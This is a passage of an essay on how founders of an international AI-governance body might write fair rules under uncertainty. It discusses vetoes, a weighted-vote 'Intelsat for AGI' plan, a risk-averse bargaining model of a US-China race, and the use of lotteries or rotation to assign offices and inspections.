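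Still, James concludes that the UN could not have existed without at least three vetoes, for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. James therefore differs little from van der Merwe and Hadshar, who also think that France's seat could easily have gone to nobody. The sceptic can accept both accounts. The founders could change the features that no indispensable power would have walked out over, and the strongest states kept the protection they cared about most.

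### A plan that gives one country 52% of the votes

Some people who want international control of AI now plan around such inequalities. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes "Intelsat for AGI", an organisation that would build AGI and approve or forbid large training runs elsewhere. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The plan leaves China out of the founding group on the presumption that the United States would not accept it.

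The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that obeyed the rules, whether or not they joined, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other founders to agree.

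That second requirement does more to restrain the United States than the first. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% and the organisation counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, a two-thirds majority by itself. The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the founders' consent, and a delegate from Canada would want to put it back.

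The author defends the American majority as feasible. The United States already dominates AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is one that it controls alone. The author concedes that the small founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only way to get meaningful international control. rosehadshar's survey of international organisations, also a rough note, gives this some support. Powerful states join more readily when votes are weighted, and the body that regulates deep-sea mining apparently lost US participation by refusing to weight them.

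The plan does not rely on American goodwill. The founders would share the data centres, half of them in the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to off switches. If technically possible, the founders would also split the encrypted models among themselves, so that no country could take them for itself. To persuade the United States to join, the others could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. The author suggests that such threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would have to concede so little.

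The original Intelsat, which Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, shows how precisely founders can fit rules to known positions. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and needed another 12.5 points for important decisions, which it could not get without some European support. On certain matters the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them.

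The United States had promised to renegotiate the terms, and in 1973 new terms capped its share at 40%. Bargaining from strength doesn't always produce permanent privileges. But losing control of a satellite network would harm the United States much less than losing control of superintelligence.

### What strong founders still would not know

Defenders of the veil can reply that founders who know their positions still don't know how an enforcer will use its power. Even in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan accepted that people with clearly defined rights may be unable to predict how a particular collective decision will affect them. The UN's founders faced many surprises. They signed the Charter 20 days before the first atomic test. In 1950 the Council passed resolutions on the Korean War while the Soviet Union was boycotting it, because members interpreted the veto rule to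 mean that an absent state could not block a resolution. In 1971 China's seat passed from the Nationalist government to its Communist enemies.

The founders of an AI enforcer would probably know even less about the future. They could not list the capabilities it would have to control in twenty years, or say who would govern their own countries. An American negotiator who secured 52% of the votes would secure them for every future president, including some she might fear. She could have good reason to limit that power even if she were certain the United States would remain the strongest country. I find this the most persuasive reply, though it depends on negotiators who care about more than their government's immediate advantage.

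Uncertainty can also make a strong state demand more protection. Roosevelt did not know whether the United States would ever have a dispute with Mexico, and he worried that it would have no vote if it did. A French diplomat reasoned in 1945 that the veto might sometimes be a grave annoyance, but could also stop the Council from meddling in French affairs. Buchanan and Tullock's choosers accept general rules partly because nobody will grant them special ones. But a state that can insist on a veto can protect itself against dangers it cannot foresee and leave weaker states exposed to them. It would have more reason to accept equal terms if it were unsure of its own future strength, as the leading countries may be while the AI race is undecided.

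## The case for agreeing while the AI race is undecided

A government that knows what it represents may still not know whether it will win the race to build advanced AI. Until it knows, it has a selfish reason to limit what the winner can do, because it might lose. Buchanan and Tullock described uncertainty that comes from rules lasting a long time and applying to everyone, but uncertainty about who will win the race will end when one side pulls clearly ahead, however the founders write the rules.

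### From Bostrom's book to a formal model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He worried that projects close to building superintelligent AI might all neglect safety to get ahead if the first to succeed would gain enormously. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on collaboration, he wanted projects to start cooperating early, while none of them knew who would benefit most. But at that stage few people would think the subject worth negotiating over. Bostrom therefore suggested starting with a "common good principle", which would commit developers to building superintelligence only for everyone's benefit and in line with widely shared ideals. One member of the reading group objected that everybody would support the principle until somebody gained an advantage.

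*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) treats the problem as one of insurance. Nobody is sure when advanced AI will arrive or who will build it, and most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, so they would gain from a scheme that shared some of the winnings. The same applies to power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. The paper calls this situation a veil of ignorance, after Rawls, but it is closer to Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty because the people in it know who they are.

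In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse applied the idea to the United States and China. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI speeds up research, including research on AI, so much that a century of technological progress might take only a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that a country would value a guarantee of 20% of the world's power and resources afterwards more than a 20% chance of everything. Both countries could therefore gain by promising, before either wins, to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country that had already won would have no reason to make that promise.

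Forethought published the fullest version of this case, *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, in March 2026. Its author, Moorhouse, also summarised it in a forum post, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, under the username finm (2026). Moorhouse thinks you can insure against losing the AI race only before you lose it, just as you can insure a house against lightning only before lightning strikes.

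### What a deal is worth at different odds

Moorhouse imagines that the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today, and that exactly one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each government's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner's utility is therefore 4 and the loser's is 0. If p is the chance that the United States wins, racing gives it an expected utility of 4p and gives China 4(1 − p).

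To compare racing with a deal, Moorhouse works out each side's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that it values as highly as a given gamble. For the United States this is 10^(4p) units, and for China it is 10^(4(1 − p)). At even odds both come to 100 units. A deal that gave each side 5,000 would therefore give it fifty times the least it would accept. The surplus from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received its minimum:

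| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 70% | 631 | 16 | 9,353 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The United States would accept an even split, 5,000 units each, as long as its chance of winning was no more than about 92%. China would accept one as long as the American chance was at least about 8%. Outside that range, both could still prefer a deal to racing, but the deal would have to favour the leader. If the American chance were 99%, the United States would insist on more than 91% of the total.

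Moorhouse also argues that the two sides should expect the surplus to shrink as they wait. If both are rational and have the same information, their current estimate of p already reflects every change they can foresee, so on average news will not change it. But each further step away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than the last, so a move away from even odds shrinks the surplus more than an equal move toward them would increase it. Suppose that the American chance is 80% and that a year's news will move it to either 70% or 90%. The surplus would rise by 944 units at 70% and fall by 2,392 at 90%.

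In this model the leader has a reason to wait, though it might seem more natural for the side that is behind to delay and hope its luck changes. If the two always divided the surplus evenly, the United States would get about 5,790 units by signing now, and either 5,310 or 6,990 by signing in a year. It would value that gamble at about 6,090, so it would wait. Moorhouse answers that China can offer it a larger share to sign early. If the United States took slightly more than 6,090 units today, China would be left with about 3,900, which is more than the 3,760 that waiting is worth to it.

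These figures also suggest that a short delay might do little harm. The two sides need a combined 9,850 units to sign today, so signing a year early gains them only 150 units in total, and a difficult negotiation could use that up. Delay does far more harm if one side might win outright in the meantime, since the winner would then have nothing to insure against.

### How much depends on the assumptions

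The surplus exists only because both governments dislike risk. If utility were linear, so that the last unit was worth as much as the first, each side would value the race at its average payout. At even odds that is 5,000.5 units each, or 10,001 together, one more than a deal could share out. There would be no surplus at any other odds either.

A square-root function lies between the two, and Moorhouse uses one in a simpler example. With the same payoffs and even odds, each side would want about 2,550 units, and the surplus would be about 4,900. The United States would then accept an even split only if its chance of winning was below about 70%, compared with 92% before.

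Nobody knows which function best describes a government. Bostrom's example about controlling ten lives is persuasive for ordinary people, but those who come to lead great powers may want power more than most. *Superintelligence 28* notes that extra resources may also lose their value more slowly in future, for instance if they can buy a longer life rather than entertainment that nobody has time for. A country with nuclear weapons might also expect to keep far more than one unit even if it lost the race. If the loser kept 100 units, each side's minimum at even odds would rise from 100 to 1,000.

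Moorhouse also assumes that somebody wins the race, which makes the case for a deal look weaker than it is. Bostrom feared that racing would lead everyone to neglect safety. If there were a 20% chance that the race left both countries with one unit each, the minimum each side would accept at even odds would fall from 100 units to about 40. Both governments have expressed concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), so the chance that both lose could matter to them as much as who wins.

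The two sides may also disagree about the odds. If each thought it had a 90% chance of winning, their minimums would add up to 7,962 units and they could still agree. At 95% each, the minimums would add up to 12,620 units, and no deal could satisfy both. With the square-root function, agreement fails once each side puts its own chance above about 70%, which two confident governments could easily do.

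Secrets do more damage to negotiations than open disagreement does. Suppose an American lab makes a breakthrough that raises the true American chance of winning the race to 97%, while Chinese officials still believe the odds are even. The American government will refuse an even split but cannot explain why without revealing the breakthrough, so Chinese officials may think it is bluffing. If it instead accepted quickly, they might infer that it had no secret advantage and regret not asking for more.

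The deal protects the contenders but does little for weak countries. A country with a 1% chance of winning would accept anything above 1.1 units, barely more than the 1 unit it would have after losing. Its rival might give up as much as 880 units to remove that remaining 1% risk, but a country with no chance of winning poses no risk, so in the model nobody has a reason to offer it anything.

### From sharing resources to writing an enforcer's rules

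Moorhouse's deal divides resources, while the founders of a world enforcer have to write rules. But the winner of the race would be tempted to break its promise to share, and one of several remedies Moorhouse suggests is a jointly built enforcer. The two countries might therefore have to agree on the enforcer's rules before either could rely on the deal.

The same logic can apply directly to the rules. Two governments with even chances of commanding the enforcer would have reason to agree that neither should command it, just as Brennan and Buchanan's community would refuse to let one randomly chosen member decide who goes to prison.

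Command is much harder to divide than resources. Two countries can take 5,000 units each, but they cannot split an order to shut down a data centre. If each had a veto, the enforcer could not act against either. Moorhouse hopes to avoid this by having jointly designed AI systems run the enforcer, since it might be possible to make their motivations tamper-proof and easy to check. In a comment on finm's post, a reader, OscarD, went further and proposed that the two countries build one superintelligence together, with some influence for each, because two separate camps might threaten or fight each other.

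A more basic problem with the argument is that uncertainty gives both governments a strong reason to agree but doesn't determine the terms. At even odds, both would prefer any split between 1% and 99% to racing. An equal split is the obvious compromise in that case, but if the United States had a 90% chance of winning, dividing the gains from agreeing evenly would give it 70% of everything. In a charter, that might mean a permanent majority of votes, much like the 52% in Forethought's Intelsat plan.

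Moorhouse accepts that the veil is only partial and expects that the more symmetrical the parties' ignorance is, the closer their agreement will be to what Harsanyi's impartial chooser would want. But symmetry between two founders does not protect a third country. If neither the United States nor China knows which of them will be stronger, each will refuse to give the other an exemption that it lacks itself, but neither has that reason to refuse an exemption for both. They could end up with something like the Security Council veto, held by two countries instead of five.

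### How undecided the race is now

The race among the leading labs is very open. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its overall index on 28 October 2026. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. The lead had also changed in earlier years. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, lists OpenAI as the record holder in late 2024, Google DeepMind at the end of March 2025 and OpenAI again about two weeks later.

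A lab that doesn't know whether it will win the race has good reason to want even-handed limits. In Moorhouse's model, if three labs each had a one-in-three chance of winning, the race would be worth about 22 units to each, compared with 3,333 for an equal share. This uncertainty applies to some rules much more than others. A lab can't easily tell whether a cap on capabilities will hold back itself or a rival next year, but it can tell whom a rule will hold back if the rule depends on something more stable, such as how its models split words into tokens. All three labs are American, however, so a change of leader among them doesn't change which country is ahead.

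The race between the United States and China is less open. In the latest direct estimate, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* on 12 November 2026 that American labs lead by six to nine months and that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity. Two weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months as China coped with export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps of four to 14 months.

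Not everyone accepts these estimates. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at one kind of coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the release as the end of the American lead, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute arguing that China had caught up. But British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model was well behind the frontier in cyber tests. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind overall.

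Some of this disagreement comes from how people measure the gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 explains that labs release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the American one that scores just above it, the one just below it, or a line through them all. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) measured the gap in performance rather than months and put it at about 3%. A Chinese official who reads that figure and an American official who reads Wang's could both be well informed and still disagree about the odds.

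Estimating the chance of winning from a gap in months is harder still. A seven-month lead might mean little if China can keep copying American advances, but it could be decisive if AI soon speeds up its own development. China also has more ways to produce a surprise than its average lag suggests. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs. Few people had heard of DeepSeek, one of those Chinese labs, before it shook American stock markets in early 2025.

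A 75% to 90% chance that the United States would win an all-out race seems reasonable, but it is only a guess. If both governments were as cautious as Moorhouse assumes, an even split would still suit the United States at those odds, and the surplus would be between about 6,000 and 9,000 units. With the square-root function, the United States would reject an even split. The two countries are probably uncertain enough about who would win to make a deal, but not uncertain enough to guarantee equal terms.

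The United States may also be able to improve its odds before it negotiates, whereas Moorhouse's model treats changes in p as news from outside. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that part of China's capability comes from American sources, including smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. If the American government expected to widen its lead by cutting these off, it would have reason to do so before negotiating, and China would have reason to negotiate soon.

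The veil hides little from nearly every other country, since none has built a frontier model since 2023 and most have no realistic chance of winning the race. They would have to rely on control of essential supplies, as the Netherlands can, or on appeals to fairness. Bostrom and colleagues make such an appeal for a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that she should receive a share of the benefits of superintelligence because she will bear her share of the risk.

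The winners might need to give up very little of their wealth to be generous to the rest of the world. Bostrom and colleagues argue that an extremely rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its income, so it matters most that the state gives more than nothing. In Moorhouse's model, the United States and China could give 190 other countries 10 units each and still have 7,900 units of surplus at even odds. Authority is harder to give away than money, however. If the same 190 countries could order inspections in California or Shenzhen, the two leaders would lose some control over their own territory, which they care about much more.

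### A convention that waits for a trigger

The founders could also agree now on when to meet, and write the rules then. MacAskill proposed this in a note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks and economic indicators, would decide when an intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States would then stop developing frontier AI for one month and hold a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and other urgent matters. Any country that also verifiably paused could send delegates.

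MacAskill wants the trigger to come before one country is far stronger than the rest, while threats to withhold equipment or steal a model still matter. He also wants it to come late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously and for AI to help the delegates deliberate. This is Bostrom's old difficulty that founders who meet early will be more uncertain but less interested, while founders who wait until everyone is interested may already know who is winning.

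The plan depends on an American lead. MacAskill argues that the United States could pause for a month and stay ahead because its lead is probably longer than that, and current estimates support him. But a government that can do this already knows a good deal about its position. He also expects the United States to make most of the important decisions, as it did with the UN Charter, so the other delegates would be bargaining with a recognised leader.

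One month is also very short compared with the roughly three years of serious planning behind the UN Charter. Bostrom and colleagues note that treaties usually take years and that the transition to superintelligence may require constitutional changes much faster. MacAskill allows for a longer convention if the delegates need one, but concedes that his plan suits an intelligence explosion that builds over months or a few years. If the explosion took only days or weeks, the convention might open after somebody had won the race.

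He has a good reply to the objection that leaders would see no need for a veil. They hold power in their own countries today, and an intelligence explosion might remove them. Like a negotiator who fears a future president, they might want limits on whoever commands the winning AI, even if they were sure their own country would win.

The convention would be more useful if the founders settled its rules beforehand. They could agree now on the trigger, the voting rule and a draft charter that takes effect unless the delegates replace it. Governments that doubt an intelligence explosion will ever happen might concede more now, since they would not expect to have to keep their promises. Once the trigger was close, every delegate would use the latest benchmark scores to judge whether the voting rule favored her country.

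### Whether early founders would know enough

Founders who agree early may not understand what they are signing. Moorhouse regards this as the main objection to early agreement and distinguishes it from ordinary bad luck. Someone whose house never burns down was still sensible to buy insurance, but founders who agree early may later see that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time. For example, in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

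A country could make the same mistake with an enforcer. Its delegates might give up a veto because they expect the enforcer to inspect a few dozen data centres, then discover ten years later that its mandate covers most of their economy. Delegates could also make moral mistakes. A charter written in 2026 might ignore digital minds or give them votes, and either choice could look terrible once people understood those minds better. Voters can usually remove a bad government, but an enforcer stronger than any state could keep a bad rule in place.

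However, if the founders wait until they are wiser and one country wins the race in the meantime, that country will decide these questions alone, and it may be no wiser than the founders would have been. The objection is stronger against detailed rules than against an agreement that nobody should command the enforcer alone, because the founders can see the danger of a single commander without understanding digital minds.

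Moorhouse proposes several safeguards, mostly with private deals in mind. People might have to show they understood the stakes before signing. A cap might stop anyone from committing more than, say, 10% of their future resources. Judges, or a future AI model chosen by both parties, might cancel a deal if one side had badly misjudged it. An enforcer's founders could apply the cap most easily, by giving the enforcer a narrow mandate. An expiry date would also limit the damage, though it would give each side another chance to bargain from strength. A test of understanding would be much harder to use, because excluding the United States or China for failing it would make the founding conference pointless.

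In a comment on finm's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that if people could trust wiser successors to cancel bad deals, they might trust them with the whole agreement. The founders would settle only the general principles and leave the terms to those successors, who might be AI systems. This would spare the founders from deciding questions they do not understand, but they might then fight over who the successors should be instead of over the terms. Later interpreters can also greatly change the meaning of a general principle, as Young's history of the word "commerce" shows.

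A power to cancel the agreement has its own danger, because the country that is ahead when a judge or an AI model strikes down the charter would gain the most. That country would be free to renegotiate from a stronger position or to act alone, so it would have a strong incentive to look for mistakes in the original reasoning. The founders could reduce that incentive by agreeing in advance on what replaces a cancelled rule, such as a simpler equal limit on every country, so that no country could escape the limits just by having the charter annulled.

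## The case for creating uncertainty by lottery

Even founders who know exactly who is ahead in the AI race can't predict the result of a fair lottery. They could create uncertainty on purpose by fixing the powers of an office first and then drawing lots for who holds it.

Vermeule calls random selection a straightforward way to produce a veil. It can keep officials from predicting who will gain from a decision, or break the link between what an official decides now and what she gets later. For example, if a lottery assigned legislators to new districts before each election, a legislator would gain little by steering money to her current voters. Vermeule notes that the French delegates who barred themselves from the next legislature could instead have filled it at random, leaving each delegate unsure whether he would sit in it.

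### What an equal chance does to a founder's incentives

In a simple example, three founders are deciding how much power to give the enforcer's director, whom one of them will appoint. They could give the director an amount x of power beyond what the job requires, such as a right to exempt sites from inspection. The founder that appoints the director would gain 3x and the other two would lose 2x each, so the three together would lose x.

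A founder sure of getting the office wants x to be as large as possible. A founder with a one-third chance of getting it has a 1/3 probability of gaining 3x and a 2/3 probability of losing 2x. That is an average loss of x/3, so this founder wants no excess power. All three founders are in the same position and can agree on that.

If a founder's chance of winning is w, its expected gain is 3xw − 2x(1 − w), or x(5w − 2). This is positive whenever w is above 40%:

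| Favoured founder's chance | Its expected gain | Expected gain of each other founder |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | −0.33x | −0.33x |
| 40% | 0 | −0.5x |
| 50% | +0.5x | −0.75x |
| 100% | +3x | −2x |

So a lottery fails if it gives one founder more than 40% of the chances, because that founder will again want a powerful office. Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the votes. If the lottery gave it 52% of the chances, its expected gain would be 0.6x.

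Even an equal lottery can still produce unfair rules. If the excess power were worth 5x to its holder instead of 3x, each founder would expect to gain x/3, and all three would vote for it. Like Harsanyi's impartial chooser, they would maximise the average, which doesn't protect whoever loses the draw. Founders who dislike risk would be more careful, but they could still agree on powers that hurt only outsiders, such as a right to seize chips from non-members.

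The charter also needs to be final before the draw. If the winner can amend it afterward, the founders have in effect drawn lots for the right to write it.

### Why constitutions almost never use lotteries

Lotteries are common in ordinary law. Courts draw jury pools at random and often choose panels of judges the same way, and governments have awarded radio spectrum by lot. These lotteries make it harder to bribe officials or manipulate the system, although people seldom defend them as veils of ignorance.

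Several scholars would extend the method to the US Supreme Court. In *Justice Without Justices* (1999), the legal scholar John McGinnis proposed abolishing the job of Supreme Court justice. Lower federal court judges, chosen by lot, would instead serve on the Court for six months or a year. The judges who chose which cases to hear would usually not know who would decide them, so they would have less reason to choose strategically. Congress also could not pick the judges it preferred. One objection is that a changing court would weaken precedent. McGinnis replied that lower-court judges are more used to following precedent, because higher courts can reverse them.

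Epps and Sitaraman (2019) proposed a similar "Supreme Court Lottery", and an article in Law & Liberty proposed filling eight seats by repeated draws from 179 appeals judges. In *Reforming the US Supreme Court Through Random Panel Assignment*, Collins suggests having three randomly chosen justices decide each case. He expects them to write more moderate opinions because a different panel could overturn an extreme one.

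These are only proposals, and the Constitution contains no explicit lottery. Vermeule finds this puzzling, because Athens chose most of its officials by lot and at least some of the classically educated framers must have known about such practices. He suggests an explanation from Elster, who argued in *Taming Chance* (1987) that people hate to admit they have no good reason to prefer one option to another, so they keep looking for a reason until they find one rather than toss a coin.

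Elster cites an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people could take one of two flats or keep looking and risk losing both. When both flats were good, but one was cheaper and the other closer to campus, more people kept looking than when both were fairly poor and one was clearly better. They seemed to want an easy decision more than a good flat. According to *Why Be Random?* (2019), even the economist Robert Aumann, whose work showed how random signals can help players coordinate, found it hard to accept that "serious people" would base important decisions on a coin flip.

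Fourteenth-century Florence chose its government by lot because its factions did not trust one another. As Elster describes the system, every three years various bodies nominated several thousand candidates, and a committee of 144 voted on each in secret. The names that won two-thirds of the votes went into bags, from which the city drew a new government every two months. No faction could bribe future officials, because nobody knew who they would be. The city also kept the approved names secret, so rejected candidates could still hope to be drawn.

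The historian Leonardo Bruni complained that the draw put unworthy people in office and removed a motive for good conduct, since nobody had to compete on reputation. Florence later filled nearly half the government from separate bags of names, which the oligarchy chose from its own members, and this system lasted another century. Powerful families would apparently accept a lottery if they controlled enough of the names in it, and a great power would probably want the same arrangement.

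Governments might accept some lotteries more readily than others. Elster tentatively found that societies have used lots more often to assign duties, such as jury service and military service, than to hand out scarce goods. Command of an enforcer is a scarce good, so governments may resist assigning it by lot. But lots can also help the loser save face. In seventeenth-century England, magistrates sometimes asked rival candidates for Parliament to draw lots, because losing by chance was less dishonourable than losing to a neighbour. The United States and China might draw lots to decide which of them chairs the first meeting, though neither would decide who commands the enforcer's forces that way.

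### Drawing inspectors for each case

A lottery suits inspections better than high office, because there are many inspections and each one matters less. Suppose an enforcer has 30 inspectors and sends a panel of three to each site. If the same three always visit a lab, the lab can control the result by bribing two of them. If a draw selects the three shortly before each visit, a lab that has bribed six of the 30 will have a majority on only about 9% of panels. It would have to bribe 15 to have an even chance of a majority.

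Athens moved in this direction with its juries. At first it assigned each juror to one court for the whole year. Later, probably because of corruption, it drew lots every morning to decide which groups of jurors went to which courts.

The person who runs the draw must not also control the schedule. Elster describes an American appeals court where one judge claimed that the court was assigning judges to civil rights cases to favour liberal results. The claim had little substance, but the court responded by separating the choice of panels from the scheduling of cases. An inspectorate could have one office draw the teams and another choose the sites, and bar the two from communicating until both had finished.

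Small panels can also be lopsided by chance. If 15 of the 30 inspectors came from each of two rival blocs, a panel of three would come entirely from one bloc about 22% of the time. A founder given such a panel would be unlikely to trust it, even if the draw was honest. Elster recommends stratified selection for juries, which means drawing separately from each important group. The enforcer could draw one inspector from each bloc and a third from a country in neither.

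### Letting randomly chosen citizens draft or ratify

The founders could also give part of the constitutional stage to citizens chosen by lot. Reich (2016), in *Incomplete Designs*, suggests choosing convention delegates who will not later run for office under the rules they write. Most randomly chosen citizens would meet that condition. An assembly of 300 would also be small enough to avoid the expressive voting seen in referendums, and few of its members could expect to run the enforcer.

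But each member would still know her nationality. If the founders drew 300 people from the whole world, the assembly would contain about 12 Americans and 50 Chinese, and the United States would be unlikely to accept its decisions. A quota for each country would solve that problem, but then the founders would have to bargain over the quotas. Reich describes a similar circular problem in writing constitutions. A society needs fair ways of choosing representatives and settling disputes before it can write a good constitution, but it probably lacks them if it is still writing one.

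Citizens would be easier to use as ratifiers. Each founding country could draw an assembly from its own population, and the charter could require every assembly's approval. These assemblies would not be impartial between countries, but they might reject privileges that negotiators wanted for officials, such as immunity from prosecution. Equality by Lot's *Benching the Ref* (2024) proposes a similar division of labour for American constitutional law, in which expert judges, selected partly at random, would decide cases and a people's assembly would review landmark rulings.

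The members of any such assembly would depend heavily on the experts who briefed them. Elster expected that if a legislature's members changed constantly, power would move to the permanent bureaucracy. In an assembly on AI, it might move to technical advisers, many of whom would have worked for the leading labs.

### Taking turns instead

Founders who dislike gambling could rotate an office among themselves on a fixed schedule. In the earlier example, each founder would gain 3x in one term and lose 2x in each of the other two, a net loss of x over the cycle. That gives all three a reason to reject excess power, even without any uncertainty.

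But taking turns works only if the founders care about later terms nearly as much as the first one. If the founder that goes first values each term at less than about 82% of the one before, its early gain outweighs its later losses. With five-year terms, a discount of 4% a year is enough to make this happen. The first founder might also use the office to cancel the others' turns.

Another weakness of fixed rotation is that everyone knows who is coming next. A lab could delay a risky project until a friendly founder took over, or start courting the next director years in advance. Elster argues that even an impartial procedure allows this kind of manipulation if people can predict its results, and that a draw at the last moment can prevent it.

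Repeated independent draws carry a different risk, a one in nine chance that the same founder wins all three terms. A compromise would be to draw each term's holder just before the term begins, but exclude previous winners until everyone has served. Nobody would know during drafting who would go first, and each founder would get one turn. The last holder in each cycle would still be predictable.

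Imperial China rotated its officials to keep them from forming alliances with the local gentry, and the Soviet Union rotated factory managers. Elster thinks that both rotation and lotteries make the worst outcomes less bad and the best outcomes less good, because officials can neither entrench themselves nor plan far ahead. That suits founders who mainly fear that the enforcer will abuse its power. If they are more afraid that it will miss a dangerous project, they may prefer an experienced director.

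### A random signal that settles who bears a burden

Suppose an illegal training run appears in a country outside the agreement. Two founders both want to stop it, but whichever one acts will face retaliation, so each hopes the other will do it. Arce and Sandler (2001) analyse games with this structure in *Transnational public goods*. In one of their examples, if only one state acts, it gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets 3. If both act, each gets 2, and if neither acts, each gets 0.

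The two states are alike, so nothing settles which of them should act. If each privately tosses a coin to decide, then a quarter of the time neither acts, and each state gets 1.5 on average. If a treaty body instead tosses a single coin in public, and the first state acts on heads and the second on tails, each gets 2 on average. Neither has a reason to disobey, because the state chosen to act would get nothing instead of 1 if it refused, and the other would lower its payoff from 3 to 2 if it also acted.

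Arce and Sandler study a more elaborate version, called a correlated strategy. The treaty body chooses at random among several combinations of actions and tells each state only its own part. They treat this as a formal model of Brennan and Buchanan's veil of uncertainty, which states deliberately build into a treaty. In a larger game, each state can contribute zero, one or two units of effort, and the body picks one of three plans with equal probability. In two of the plans, one state contributes two units and the other contributes one. In the third, both contribute two. Each state's expected payoff is about 3.67. Without the body's instructions, one state contributes one unit and gets 1, while the other contributes nothing and gets 3.

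These instructions are only just self-enforcing, though. A state told to contribute two units expects 3.25 whether it obeys, contributes one unit, or contributes nothing. A government facing angry voters might need a stronger reason to obey. The public coin produces a smaller gain in its own game, but obeying it is strictly better than disobeying.

Something other than a coin can serve as the signal. In Arce and Sandler's example of peacekeeping, the location of a crisis can determine who sends troops. Australia contributes more in the Pacific and NATO's members contribute more in Europe, and governments negotiate such an arrangement without knowing where the next crisis will be. An AI treaty could likewise make the nearest founder responsible for stopping an illegal project. But a founder that expected most such projects to appear in its own region would object, and would probably prefer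 the coin.

The model assumes the states are identical. Arce and Sandler say that if the states differed, they could misstate their preferences to influence the rules, and would need something like Rawls's veil to see themselves as equals. Arce and Sandler also find that a random signal is less necessary when one state can act much more cheaply than the other, since that state will tend to do more of the work anyway. The United States might therefore carry out most of the enforcer's operations, and could then demand more control over them.

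### What a draw leaves unchanged

A lottery can assign an office, but the founders keep their armies and data centres. A director appointed by a weaker founder might hesitate to give orders to a stronger one, and everyone would know this before the draw. A lottery is therefore most useful for jobs whose power comes entirely from the charter, such as inspecting or judging disputes.

The strongest founder must also prefer the lottery to having no agreement. Suppose it values going alone at 60, controlling the top office at 100 and living under another founder's director at 30. An equal chance among three founders is worth about 53 to it, so it refuses. It would need a chance of about 43% to accept, but in the earlier example any chance above 40% makes a founder want excess power, so no weighting would both satisfy this founder and keep it impartial. The other founders would do better to keep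 the chances equal and offer it something else worth about 7, such as money or chips.

The losers also have to believe the draw was fair. Elster retells Herodotus's story of Darius and his rivals, who agreed that the Persian throne should go to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place. Darius rigged the contest by taking his horse there beforehand with a mare. Even honest organisers can run a faulty draw. In the American military draft of 1940, none of the numbers between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws from a pool of 9,000, a result that was practically impossible by chance. Poor mixing spoiled the draft lottery of 1970 as well.

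Elster describes a safeguard in which one party chooses the random event and another decides which outcome favours whom. Three founders could also each seal a whole number in an envelope, open the envelopes together, add up the numbers and divide by three. The remainder (0, 1 or 2) would determine the winner. As long as one founder chose its number at random and kept it secret, the others could not control the result. The founders would still need a penalty for any founder that refused to open its envelope after seeing the other two numbers.

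Even a perfectly run lottery may not satisfy the loser. Elster observes that an equal chance can seem fair before the result is known, but afterwards the losing side may protest that nobody gave its case a proper hearing.

### The costs in information and energy

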